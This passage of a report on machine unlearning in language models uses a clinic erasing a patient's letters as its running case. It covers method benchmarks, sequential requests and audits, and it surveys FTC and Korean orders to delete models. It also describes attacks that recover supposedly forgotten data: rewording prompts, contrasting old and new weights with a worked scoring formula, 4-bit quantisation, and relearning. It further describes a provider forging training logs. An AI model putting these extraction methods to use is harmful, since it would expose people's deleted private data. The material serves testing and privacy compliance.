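The broadest recent comparison, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), tested eleven methods on forgetting, the model's remaining ability, resistance to leakage, and whether the provider could show that it had treated the deleted data differently. No method passed all four tests. The table gives some results for an 8-billion-parameter model that had to forget 20 authors. Higher is better in every column.

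| Method | Forgetting | Remaining ability | Resistance to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| NPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| SimNPO | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| NPO with GapVeil | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In this comparison, models treated with RMU or DPO forget the authors and keep nearly everything else, but their answers about those authors look odd enough for an outsider to notice.

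GapVeil, Tiwary and colleagues' own addition, does best overall, but it is really an output filter. The original model, with nothing erased, drafts each answer. The system then calculates how much less likely the unlearned model finds the draft, as an average over its tokens of

log p(original model) − log p(unlearned model).

If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft, and the original model tries again without the content words it used before. On the MUSE news articles, GapVeil often blocked answers it should have allowed, because the articles to forget were similar to the articles to keep. With GapVeil, the average score for remaining ability fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The clinic's letters are also very similar to one another.

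The system with the best scores in the table therefore keeps the complete original model in service. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the weights might use the gap to extract the data that people had asked to delete. They advise against using their approach on open-weight models without other safeguards.

Most of these scores also require a retrained model for comparison, but an operator who has one can deploy it instead of unlearning. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes a test that uses random noise planted in the training data and needs no retrained model. For a model trained without the noise, the test score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noise raises the average score, and successful unlearning should return it to zero. Like a canary, the noise must be added before training, so the clinic cannot use this test on its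 current model.

### One request after another

Erasure requests arrive at different times. The clinic has a month to answer each one, so if a second patient writes five weeks after the first, it cannot handle both requests together. Lee, Huang and colleagues simulated successive requests by splitting a set of news articles into four parts and removing the parts from models one after another. The models' remaining abilities tended to decline with each removal.

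Small losses add up. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a method often loses much more than 3% of a model's utility per request, and that operators should expect far more than 20 requests. Even at 3%, after 20 requests the model would keep

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

of its original utility.

Removals made in sequence also cause larger losses than the same removals made separately. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found this when comparing the two at a similar level of forgetting, and the difference grew as removals accumulated. One reason is that requests often concern similar content. The first removal partly erases the material covered by the second, so another full round of unlearning changes the model more than necessary. Patient letters follow the same few templates, so the clinic should expect this problem.

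That paper's method, ALKN, is meant to limit the damage by changing only selected parts of the model. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) found that neither ALKN nor another method, O³, maintained both forgetting and utility as requests accumulated, because changes to separate weights can still affect the same answers. It proposes restricting the direction of each new change. If g is the gradient of an earlier request's objective and d is the new change to the weights, the earlier objective changes by approximately g · d. The method removes the part of d that makes g · d nonzero. This preserved more utility on TOFU without weakening forgetting, but the approximation holds only for small changes. *FIT to Forget* (2026) also reports better results than ALKN and O³, using a method that skips redundant data and chooses which layers to change for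 each request.

An operator can avoid the sequence by going back to the original model each time and unlearning everyone who has asked so far, but it then has to keep both the original model and the data of everyone it has promised to forget. Retraining from the published weights requires neither, and it costs the clinic the same $50 every time.

### Removing records and suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers both removing all of a record's influence on the weights (removal) and keeping certain content out of the model's answers (suppression). A method that achieves one of these goals may not achieve the other.

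Filters can suppress information without removing it from a model. Less obviously, a model can still produce information whose source was deleted or left out of training. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Some were people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, and the model can still draw something very like him. A text model can likewise produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. In the metformin example, even the retrained model gives the patient a 73% chance of diabetes once a user mentions her medicine.

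Deciding what to remove is also hard. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover family photos, or photos in which the person is only in the background. The clinic would face the same question about the letter on the patient's husband that mentions her illness. Removing that letter would also delete information about her husband, who has not requested deletion.

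They doubt that unlearning methods will deliver full legal compliance, and they want policymakers to decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each area of law. Removal may still be enough for some requests. If a person complains that a company used her data without consent, a filter would not resolve the complaint, but retraining without that data might, even if the model can still make guesses about her from data that other people agreed to share.

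Many people, however, may care only about what others can find out. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression is often what interested parties really want. As a precedent, they cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on what Google had to do when someone asked it to remove search results about them. Google had to remove the links from its results in the EU and take measures to prevent or "at the very least, seriously discourage" users there from reaching them by searching for the person's name. It did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. On this reasoning, it is enough that a model practically never reveals a fact.

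The comparison with search engines is weaker for the clinic, because it wrote the letters and trained the model on them itself, while Google pointed to pages that other people had published. Google also controlled the only way to search its index, whereas a copy of the clinic's model weights works just as well outside the clinic's control. A good filter may be enough to protect the patient from a curious receptionist, but it is useless against someone who steals the weights. Approximate unlearning helps against the thief only if the thief cannot undo it.

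## Testing whether the data can be recovered after unlearning

Someone who obtains the weights of an unlearned model can query it as often as they like, compare it with an older copy, compress it or train it further. Researchers have tried all of these on models that had passed the usual tests of forgetting, and recovered much of the "forgotten" material. The amount depended on the unlearning method and the tester's access.

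Every recovery test needs a control, because a model can answer correctly without having retained the data. The best control is a model that never saw the data, usually one retrained without it. For example, if an unlearned model names a patient's diagnosis correctly in 10% of its answers and the control's rate is also 10%, the correct answers are probably guesses, but if the control's rate is only 1%, the unlearned model has probably retained some of the data.

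### Asking questions

A tester with the least access can only type prompts and read the answers. The clinic could repeat the extraction test it ran before unlearning, but it would have to vary the prompts more, because unlearning may suppress an answer only when the prompt is worded as it was in the unlearning data.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on questions about hazardous biology. Simply rephrasing a question, or putting five solved examples before it, could raise the model's accuracy more than tenfold. *TULIP* (2026) reports a similar weakness in NPO and SimNPO, whose forget quality drops sharply when questions about TOFU's invented authors are reworded. The paper's own method, which changes the internal signals from which the answer can be read, holds up much better.

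Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that nobody can try every prompt, so passing a test that only asks the model questions proves little. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) report in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that checks on outputs alone have also accepted unchanged models.

### Comparing the model before and after

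Even a properly retrained model can help someone recover the deleted record if that person also has the old model. The record caused the difference between the two, so the difference contains information about it.

The line fitted to five points shows how this works. It was y = 0.2 + 1.6x with the point (5, 10) and y = 2.0 + 0.7x without it. Suppose an outsider sees both lines but none of the points, and knows only that there were originally five, with an average x of 3 and an average x² of 11. Going from the new line to the old one changes the intercept by −1.8 and the slope by 0.9. The outsider calculates

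−1.8 + 3 × 0.9 = 0.9

3 × (−1.8) + 11 × 0.9 = 4.5.

Dividing the second result by the first gives the deleted point's x, which is 5. Multiplying the first result by the number of points gives 4.5, the point's height above the new line. The new line has a height of 5.5 at x = 5, so the deleted y was 5.5 + 4.5 = 10, and the outsider has recovered the whole record. The method fails only for a point whose deletion leaves the line unchanged, such as (3, 5).

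Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, did the same with many variables at once. Their attacker has the model's weights from before and after the deletion, and estimates the averages from public data about similar people. On US census data about income, they reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly, even though they had fully retrained the model after each deletion. Before the deletion, a membership test on a model of this kind did little better than guessing, so the deletion itself exposed people whom the original model had hardly put at risk. They also recovered recognisable pictures from simple image classifiers. They suggest differential privacy as a remedy.

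They deleted one record at a time. With a fitted line, deleting several records together combines their effects on the line, so handling requests in batches should give some protection. Batching may not help with language models. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that the size of the forget set made little difference for these models.

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to language models that they had retrained without the forget set. At each step their attack scores the possible next tokens by

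log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the two models and w is a constant of about 1.4 to 2. It considers only tokens that the old model finds reasonably likely. Suppose a note continues with a diagnosis. The old model gives asthma 40% and the true answer, lupus, 30%, while the new model gives asthma 50% and lupus 5%. The old model alone would answer asthma. With w = 2, the score ranks tokens by p_old² ÷ p_new, which is 0.32 for asthma and 1.8 for lupus, so the attack picks lupus.

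The test used a model fine-tuned on synthetic medical notes and assumed that the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and visit date. The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest of a deleted note exactly.

| Models available to the attacker | Exact reproduction |
|---|---|
| New model only | 0% |
| Old model only | 14% |
| Both | 21% |

Most of the danger comes from the old model, and the new one raises it by half. One defence, adding ten times as much unrelated text as the forget set to the retraining, reduced extraction only slightly. Another defence, adding noise to the training, brought the attack down to roughly the level of the old model alone when there was enough noise, but it also destroyed most of what the model had learned from the remaining data. The clinic can protect the patient better by making sure that nobody has the old weights.

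### Looking at internal activity

A tester with more access can run the model and read its activations, often using a probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect a fact in those activations. Deeb and Roger warn that a probe may find nothing even when the weights still hold the fact. Probes had little success on models treated with RMU, but people could still extract the information with carefully written prompts.

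Zhou and colleagues use activations to check whether unlearning took place at all. Their verifier gives the old and new models the same records and measures four things:

- whether different units become active
- how far the activations move
- whether a record still has the same nearest neighbours among other records
- how well similar records still support its position

It then compares the requested records with similar ones that the provider kept. It accepts the claim only if at least two of the four measures changed more for the requested records than chance would explain.

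Averaged over data sets and unlearning methods, the verifier correctly accepted 94.9% of unlearning runs when the request concerned individual records, and 98.9% when it concerned a whole category. It also rejected more than 99% of false claims. Without the comparison with kept records, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 77.4% in one experiment on individual records.

The verifier was much less reliable when the provider removed only some of the requested records. When retraining left out only three quarters of them, the verifier still accepted the result in 65% of trials. For the clinic, that would be like leaving one of the four letters in the training file. Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and in their main experiments a request for individual records covered 10% of the data. The clinic's four letters are 0.008% of its collection, so their effect on the activations would be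 far harder to distinguish from chance.

### Compressing the weights

A tester with the full weights can change them. The easiest change is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. People routinely quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, so they can undo unlearning unintentionally.

In a common method, the program divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. With N bits, the step size is

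largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 2^(N−1).

A step is therefore 16 times as wide with 4 bits as with 8. Unlearning usually changes the weights very little, because developers want to preserve the model's other abilities. If the old and new values of a weight round to the same number, compression cancels the change. *FIT to Forget* gives an example in which an original weight of 2.301 and an unlearned weight of 2.413 both become 2.286.

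*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six variants of gradient ascent and NPO on the MUSE benchmark. With the variants designed to preserve the model's abilities, the model kept on average 21% of the knowledge it was meant to lose, and 83% after compression to 4 bits. Compression to 8 bits had little effect. The table gives some scores, out of 100, for reproducing the Harry Potter books.

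| Model | Before compression | After compression to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Compression did not recover the books from the retrained model, which is the control, so the score of 66.0 for NPO is strong evidence that the text was still in the weights. The rise from 0.0 to 17.9 for gradient difference is weaker evidence, because the control scored nearly as high. After gradient ascent alone, compression failed to recover the text only because the unlearning had ruined the model.

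Zhang and colleagues proposed a partial fix called SURE. It uses a higher learning rate, so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding, but applies them only to the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. With SURE, NPO's score for reproducing the books stayed at zero after compression. But when they added SURE to gradient difference, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

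The problem was still common in 2026. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that 4-bit compression generally weakened unlearning, and TULIP withstood 8 bits but was less robust at 4. Other recent methods do better:

- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also give poor predictions on the forget set, so that rounding does little harm. The required change affects only about 0.1% of the parameters.
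- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a score of 0.87 for reproducing the books after 4-bit compression. On news articles, compression raised the model's score for answering questions by about 9 points to 28.8. Zhang and colleagues' retrained model scored 36.0 after compression, so if the two set-ups are comparable, 28.8 is no sign of hidden knowledge.

Compression tools round a model's numbers in different ways, so *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tests each tool separately. It excludes the forgotten material from any text used to tune the compression. It counts a higher score on that material as recovery only if scores on comparable control questions have not risen by a similar amount.

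### Training the model further

Training the unlearned model on some of the deleted material is a stronger test, but it needs careful design. If the tester trains the model on the patient's diagnosis and the model then names it, the model may have relearned the diagnosis from the test.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the deleted facts into two groups. They make the model unlearn both groups, retrain it on one, and test it only on the other. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some does not help anyone guess the rest. For example, knowing the birth years of 600 strangers does not help anyone guess the birth year of another. If the model can give that year only after retraining, the information must already have been in its weights, and retraining has removed whatever kept the model from using it.

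They mainly used a model with 8 billion parameters and tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Their recovery rate is

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when one method was made so strong that the model's accuracy on other multiple-choice questions dropped to 25%, about the level of guessing, retraining still brought back most of the deleted facts.

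The clinic's model learned the letters in fine-tuning, and the results for fine-tuned facts were mixed. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birth years and then used three methods to unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, including gradient difference. A control model that had never seen any of the birth years answered at most 31.2% of the test questions correctly after retraining. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, a recovery rate below 35% is close to the control's result, so gradient difference may have removed most of this information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They caution that they tried only one data set of fine-tuned facts.

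A low recovery rate does not prove that the data was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. But the test can detect fairly selective hiding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's, using a method that ensured the hidden years remained in the weights. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the hidden years from about 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of those years quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

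Other researchers measure how quickly a model relearns the deleted material itself. Fast relearning suggests that the model still held the information, since recovering it takes less training than learning it from scratch. To judge what counts as fast, the tester needs to know how long a model retrained without the material would take. If the unlearned model reproduces a deleted letter after 3 training steps and the retrained model needs 40, the gap suggests that the unlearned model kept some of the letter. If both need 3, the letter is easy to learn, and the test doesn't show whether the unlearned model kept any of it.

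Attackers may not need any of the deleted material, since Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance. *RepSelect* (2026) presents a method that resists this much better. After a model unlearned hazardous biology, neither compressing it nor training it on ordinary biology texts or Wikipedia articles raised the probability of correct answers by more than 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on material related to the deleted facts was still the strongest attack against every method in the paper, so a tester should include it. Trying many learning rates is also worthwhile, because Deeb and Roger searched a wide range of settings and recovered the information from a model designed to resist further training.

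### Why the weights prove nothing

These tests can show that a model has kept information it was meant to unlearn. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a provider cannot prove the information is gone by showing that the model's weights match those of a model retrained without it, because the same weights can arise with or without a given record.

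Nobody can tell from the fitted line whether the point (3, 5) was in the data. Thudi and colleagues compare a model to a castle built from toy bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, the builder can give one of them a spare brick without changing the castle, and inspecting the castle won't reveal whose brick is in it.

A provider might instead offer a training log that lists the batch of records used at each step and the weights before and after it. An auditor could repeat each step and check that it produces the next set of weights. But each step depends only on the average correction over a batch, and a different batch can have nearly the same average. A dishonest provider could keep the old model and, in the log, replace every batch containing the deleted record with a similar one without it. The auditor has to tolerate small differences because rounding varies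 across hardware, so the false log may pass.

Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found substitutes that reproduced a step with an error of about one millionth. They present this as an initial result and do not claim to defeat every possible check. If the training program produced exactly the same numbers each time, as the replay system that Abdullah X built does, the auditor would not need to allow for any error, and a swap would be much harder.

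They conclude that a provider can only show that it followed a particular procedure, and that the provider must commit to this procedure in advance and have an outsider audit it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) notes that a provider that can choose new random settings at each check could in principle produce outputs that look right without deleting anything.

Cryptography can provide a stricter audit. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues describe a method in which the provider proves mathematically that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the record is not in the new training set. They implemented the method for linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks.

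An audit of the procedure can establish that the clinic left out the four letters, but the model might still reveal the diagnosis. A recovery test may detect this, although it cannot establish how the clinic made the model.

### Auditing the unlearning method

Confirming that the provider followed an approximate method's procedure is not enough, because the procedure itself may not work. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, which calculates a minimum ε for a method, is particularly useful for finding certificates whose assumptions do not hold. One method's proof covers only models whose error has a simple bowl shape. When they applied the method to an image network, which lacks that shape, the minimum ε was 142.5, worse than for any of the methods without a certificate.

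A low minimum is much weaker evidence. For one certified method, the audit returned a value near zero even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000. Gradient ascent followed by ordinary fine-tuning had a minimum of 0.17 on Shakespeare's text but about 80 on images. The audit is also expensive. For methods without a certificate, it took 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which would cost the clinic at least $3,000 at $50 for each training.

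Tiwary and colleagues propose a check that a provider can run on its own model. It uses the same probability gap as their GapVeil filter, measured between the original and the unlearned model. A method counts as auditable if this gap is reliably larger for the deleted items than for the kept ones. In their main comparison on TOFU, eight of eleven methods met this condition.

This gives a patient some evidence that the provider treated her letters differently, but doesn't show that they are gone. A provider can train a model specifically to widen the gap, as Tiwary and colleagues do. The patient also has to trust the provider's calculation, and a large gap may help an outsider discover that her data was once in the model.

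### A test plan for the clinic

Suppose the clinic has made two candidates to replace its old model. It made one by applying gradient difference to the old weights and the other by fine-tuning the published weights again on the remaining 49,996 letters. The retrained model also serves as the control.

Before looking at any results, the clinic writes down its tests and what will count as a failure. It uses the patient's borrowed copies of her four letters and the same 199 control letters. One of her letters fails if it scores higher than all 199 controls.

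| Access | What the clinic does | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Repeats the extraction test with reworded prompts and with example letters in the prompt | A letter that beats every control |
| Old and new models | Combines their predictions to reconstruct the four letters | Passages that neither model reveals alone |
| Internal activity | Compares activations for her letters with those for similar kept letters, as extra evidence only | A change specific to her letters |
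| Full weights | Compresses each candidate to 8 and 4 bits with every tool it might use | A letter that beats every control, or scores far above the retrained model |
| Full weights | Trains each candidate on letters 3 and 4, then tests letters 1 and 2, at several learning rates | The same |

For the last test, the clinic has to choose passages in letters 1 and 2 that nobody could infer from letters 3 and 4, such as a laboratory result or an unusual dose. A diagnosis that appears in all four letters would be useless. The clinic should also train on other patients' letters alone, as a thief who had none of the patient's letters might do.

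Each test has at most a 2% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in five tests is at most 10%. The clinic should repeat a failed test with new control letters before drawing a conclusion, but it should not drop the test.

The results for letter 1 might look like this (they are invented). In every column, the highest control scores about one in a billion.

| Model | As it is | After 4-bit compression | After training on letters 3 and 4 |
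|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Gradient difference | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| Retrained | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 billion |

The gradient-difference model passes the first test and fails the other two. Compressing it to run on a cheaper computer would accidentally restore the passage. The retrained model passes all three tests, so the clinic should use it.

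The retrained model is still worth testing, because the clinic may have used an old copy of the training file by mistake, or started from one of its own checkpoints instead of the published weights. A copy of letter 1 filed under another patient's name would also produce a high score.

The clinic then has someone who did not do the work audit its procedure. It gives the auditor the training file, the program, the random seed and a digital fingerprint of the published weights. The auditor searches the file for the patient's name and for distinctive phrases from her letters, then repeats the training on the same type of hardware. If the program is set up to give identical results each time, the auditor's weights should match the clinic's exactly. This costs the clinic another $50, but a developer of a large model could hardly offer the same check.

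The clinic has to finish the comparisons with the old model before it destroys the old weights. It should also delete the test models, since some of them were trained on letters 3 and 4.

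## Destroying the model and tracing its copies

The clinic's retrained model passed its recovery tests, so the clinic can put it into service and delete the old one. Other developers may have to delete a model without a replacement, for example if filters and unlearning failed the tests and they no longer have the training data to retrain. Deleting the whole model removes the need to find one person's data in the weights, but it is difficult to find every copy of the model, including those that other organisations hold.

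### The files that make up a model

Training and running a model produce many files besides the final weights. The sizes below are for a model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bytes per weight.

| File | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The model that the doctors use | 32 GB |
| Checkpoints | Earlier versions of the weights | 32 GB each |
| Optimiser state | The training program's running averages, usually saved with each checkpoint | 64 GB each |
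| Compressed versions | The weights at 4 bits each | About 4 GB |
| Test models | Versions that the clinic made for its recovery tests | 32 GB each |
| Caches and logs | Recent prompts and answers, and intermediate results that the software saves to avoid recalculating them | Varies |
| Backups and installation packages | Copies of any of the above | Varies |

The optimiser state is easy to overlook because nobody needs it to run the model. The optimiser is the part of the training program that sets the size of each correction. A common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. At each step it updates one of them with the latest gradient, which is the direction and strength of the correction that the current batch of letters calls for:

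new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest gradient.

A batch's share of this average halves about every seven steps. The other average, of squared gradients, usually has a factor of 0.999, so a batch's share of it halves about every 700 steps. If the clinic saved a checkpoint shortly after training on letter 3, the optimiser state still contains a fairly fresh trace of that letter.

All of these are ordinary files, so the storage standards apply to them. If the old model's files have their own encryption key, the clinic can erase that key. Otherwise, it has to move everything it wants to keep to another drive and purge the original.

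Incomplete erasure of a weights file is a risk. The clinic started from published weights, so someone who recovered half of its file could fill in the rest from the published version. The result might be a working model that still holds some of what the clinic's model learned from the letters.

The clinic can keep the published weights, because they never contained anything from its letters.

### Orders to delete a model

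Since 2019, regulators have ordered companies to delete models, a remedy US lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. These orders dealt with the unlawful collection or use of many people's data, not with one person's erasure request.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the first such order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had deceptively collected data through a Facebook app. According to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), at most 270,000 people used the app, but the firm obtained data about another 50 to 65 million. The FTC's *Final Order* required it to destroy the data and everything derived from it "in whole or in part", including algorithms and equations. In separate settlements, the FTC also required two people involved, Nix and Kogan, to destroy derived algorithms.

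Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company turned on face recognition for most mobile users, who could not turn it off, and kept photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* requires Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* reports that Commissioner Chopra called this a "course correction" because earlier settlements over similar conduct had let companies keep what they built.

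In 2022 the FTC obtained nearly the same wording against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They offered a weight-management app for children as young as eight. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the FTC alleged that they collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies also paid $1.5 million.

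The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops to look for suspected shoplifters, and in 2023 the FTC alleged that it had done so unfairly. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using the technology in shops for five years. It also required the company to find every third party, other than government bodies, that had received the images or any model derived from them, and tell each one to delete them.

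South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, acted against a company that had received personal data from another company. In 2018, the payment service Kakao Pay sent Alipay information on about 16 million users without their consent, to help Alipay build a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. Kakao Pay later sent data daily, eventually covering about 40 million people, although fewer than 20% of its users had iPhones registered for such payments. The PIPC (2025) fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model "to address the root cause". In June 2026, a Seoul court upheld the sanctions on Kakao Pay, according to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026). That case did not concern the order to Alipay.

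| Company | Deadline for deleting models | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 10 days | Sworn statement, and a sworn list of everyone who received the data or anything derived from it |
| Everalbum | 90 days | Sworn statement, and a sworn compliance report after a year |
| WW and Kurbo | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | 45 days | Sworn statement, and any replies from third parties |
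| Alipay | None announced | None announced |

The phrase "in whole or in part" makes the US orders very broad. The FTC only has to show that the company used the data to develop a model, not that the model memorised any of it. This avoids the dispute over whether weights contain personal data. But read literally, the phrase would require a company to destroy a model because of one unlawful photo among a million.

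An officer's sworn statement that a model was deleted is much weaker proof than a storage engineer would expect. An officer who lies under oath risks prosecution, but an honest one may not know about a checkpoint on an old server. In its orders for Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Rite Aid, the FTC did not define "delete" or specify how much recovery effort the deletion had to withstand. It could demand Everalbum's records, interview its staff and have investigators pose as customers. These investigators might notice that a supposedly deleted model was still running, but they could not find a copy stored offline.

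The FTC now seems less keen on the remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Meador as saying in March that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with Match Group Americas and the dating service OkCupid. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) concerns user data that OkCupid gave to a face-recognition company despite its promises to users. The settlement required no payment or deletion.

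The recipient, Clarifai, deleted the data anyway, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC in April and says it also deleted the models trained on the photos. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, so it may have used those models for years.

A copyright case ended differently. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and copies made from them, but not to destroy or retrain any model. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use under US law, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. A similar remedy would require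 the clinic to delete its patient's four letters but let it keep running the old model.

### When deleting a whole model is justified

The case for deletion rests partly on deterrence. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that many complex models take years and millions of dollars to develop and are hard to replace. A company the size of WW can treat a $1.5 million penalty as a business expense, but losing the product is harder to absorb. In IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the privacy lawyer Min similarly argues that deletion removes "the very asset an AI developer hopes to monetize". He adds that European authorities have so far focused on the underlying data.

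Deletion also gives more certainty than unlearning. The clinic could not tell from its tests whether the old model still held anything from letters 3 and 4. That no longer matters once every copy of the model is gone, because nobody can then compress or retrain it to recover anything it still held.

The main objection to destroying a model is that one person's data may be a tiny part of what the company loses. A developer might have to give up a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and everyone who relies on the model would lose it. The law firm Mintz quotes FTC Commissioner Slaughter, who based the remedy on the power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". A developer whose training data was lawful except for one memorised letter could use that principle to argue against deleting the model.

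The existing orders are therefore weak precedents for an individual request. Everalbum and Alipay built their models on large amounts of data that the regulators considered unlawfully obtained or used, so removing a few records would have solved little. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* notes that the remedy has since spread beyond unlawfully collected data and asks what makes it appropriate for a particular harm. The legal basis is also less settled than the number of orders suggests. Gesser and colleagues observe that the FTC can often obtain remedies in a settlement that a court might not order, and none of its four targets here fought the deletion in court.

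Deterrence is also a weaker argument when the developer's only fault was training a model that memorised a letter. If a developer could lose its whole model because it found that letter, it has a reason not to look. A sensible regulator could instead set a deadline for retraining, and order deletion only if the developer misses it or the new model fails. This would still push developers to keep their training data and plan for erasure. The clinic can replace its model for about $50, so it has no good argument for keeping the old one.

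### Descendants in other hands

Deleting every file in the clinic does not affect copies elsewhere. Graßhoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for models that others derive from an earlier one without enough transparency to trace them. Each can be another copy of the personal data, held by another organisation. Companies in a model supply chain usually know only the organisations they deal with directly. A patient who uses one model may not know that it was derived from another.

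A descendant can keep a letter in several ways. Fine-tuning adds new corrections to the old weights, and a memorised passage may survive them. Some developers merge two models by averaging their weights. If both started from the same published model, the result is

published weights + ½ × (changes from model A) + ½ × (changes from model B),

so half of every change that the clinic's letters made is still there. Only a test can show whether that is enough to reproduce a passage. A distilled model, which learns from another model's answers, contains none of the original weights but can still learn a diagnosis if the answers reveal it.

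These descendants are also hard to recognise. The clinic can search for files with the same digital fingerprint as its weights file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights directly may reveal a fine-tuned copy, because its weights stay close to the original's, but this will not work for a distilled model with a different structure.

A company that continually updates a model also creates descendants of it in-house. Alipay kept updating its scoring model with data from Kakao Pay, so each version built on the ones before it. Destroying only the original would have left its influence in all the later versions.

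The developer's duties depend on how it distributed the model. Graßhoff and colleagues note that a developer that only offers the model as an online service has to update it in just one place. If the developer gave the weights to particular organisations, Article 19 of the GDPR normally requires it to tell each of them about the erasure. The French regulator, the CNIL, says the developer should also send them an updated model and, where necessary, require them by contract to use only the new version.

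A notified recipient learns that it may hold data it has its own duty to erase, but the notice itself doesn't erase anything. The patient can ask the developer who the recipients are. The Rite Aid order goes further than Article 19 because the company had to demand written confirmation of deletion and forward any replies to the FTC. But the order covered only recipients of material from Rite Aid's own businesses, and they may have passed copies on to others.

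A recipient who keeps the old model after receiving the updated one can compare the two, which Wu and colleagues showed makes it easier to reconstruct a deleted record. The developer should therefore ask recipients to confirm that they have deleted the old version.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that publishes its weights may not know who has them. Graßhoff and colleagues cite over a billion downloads of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Many were probably repeat downloads, but that still leaves far too many recipients to contact. In this situation, Article 17(2) requires only reasonable steps to inform them. The developer can post a notice and remove the file from its own site to prevent new downloads from there.

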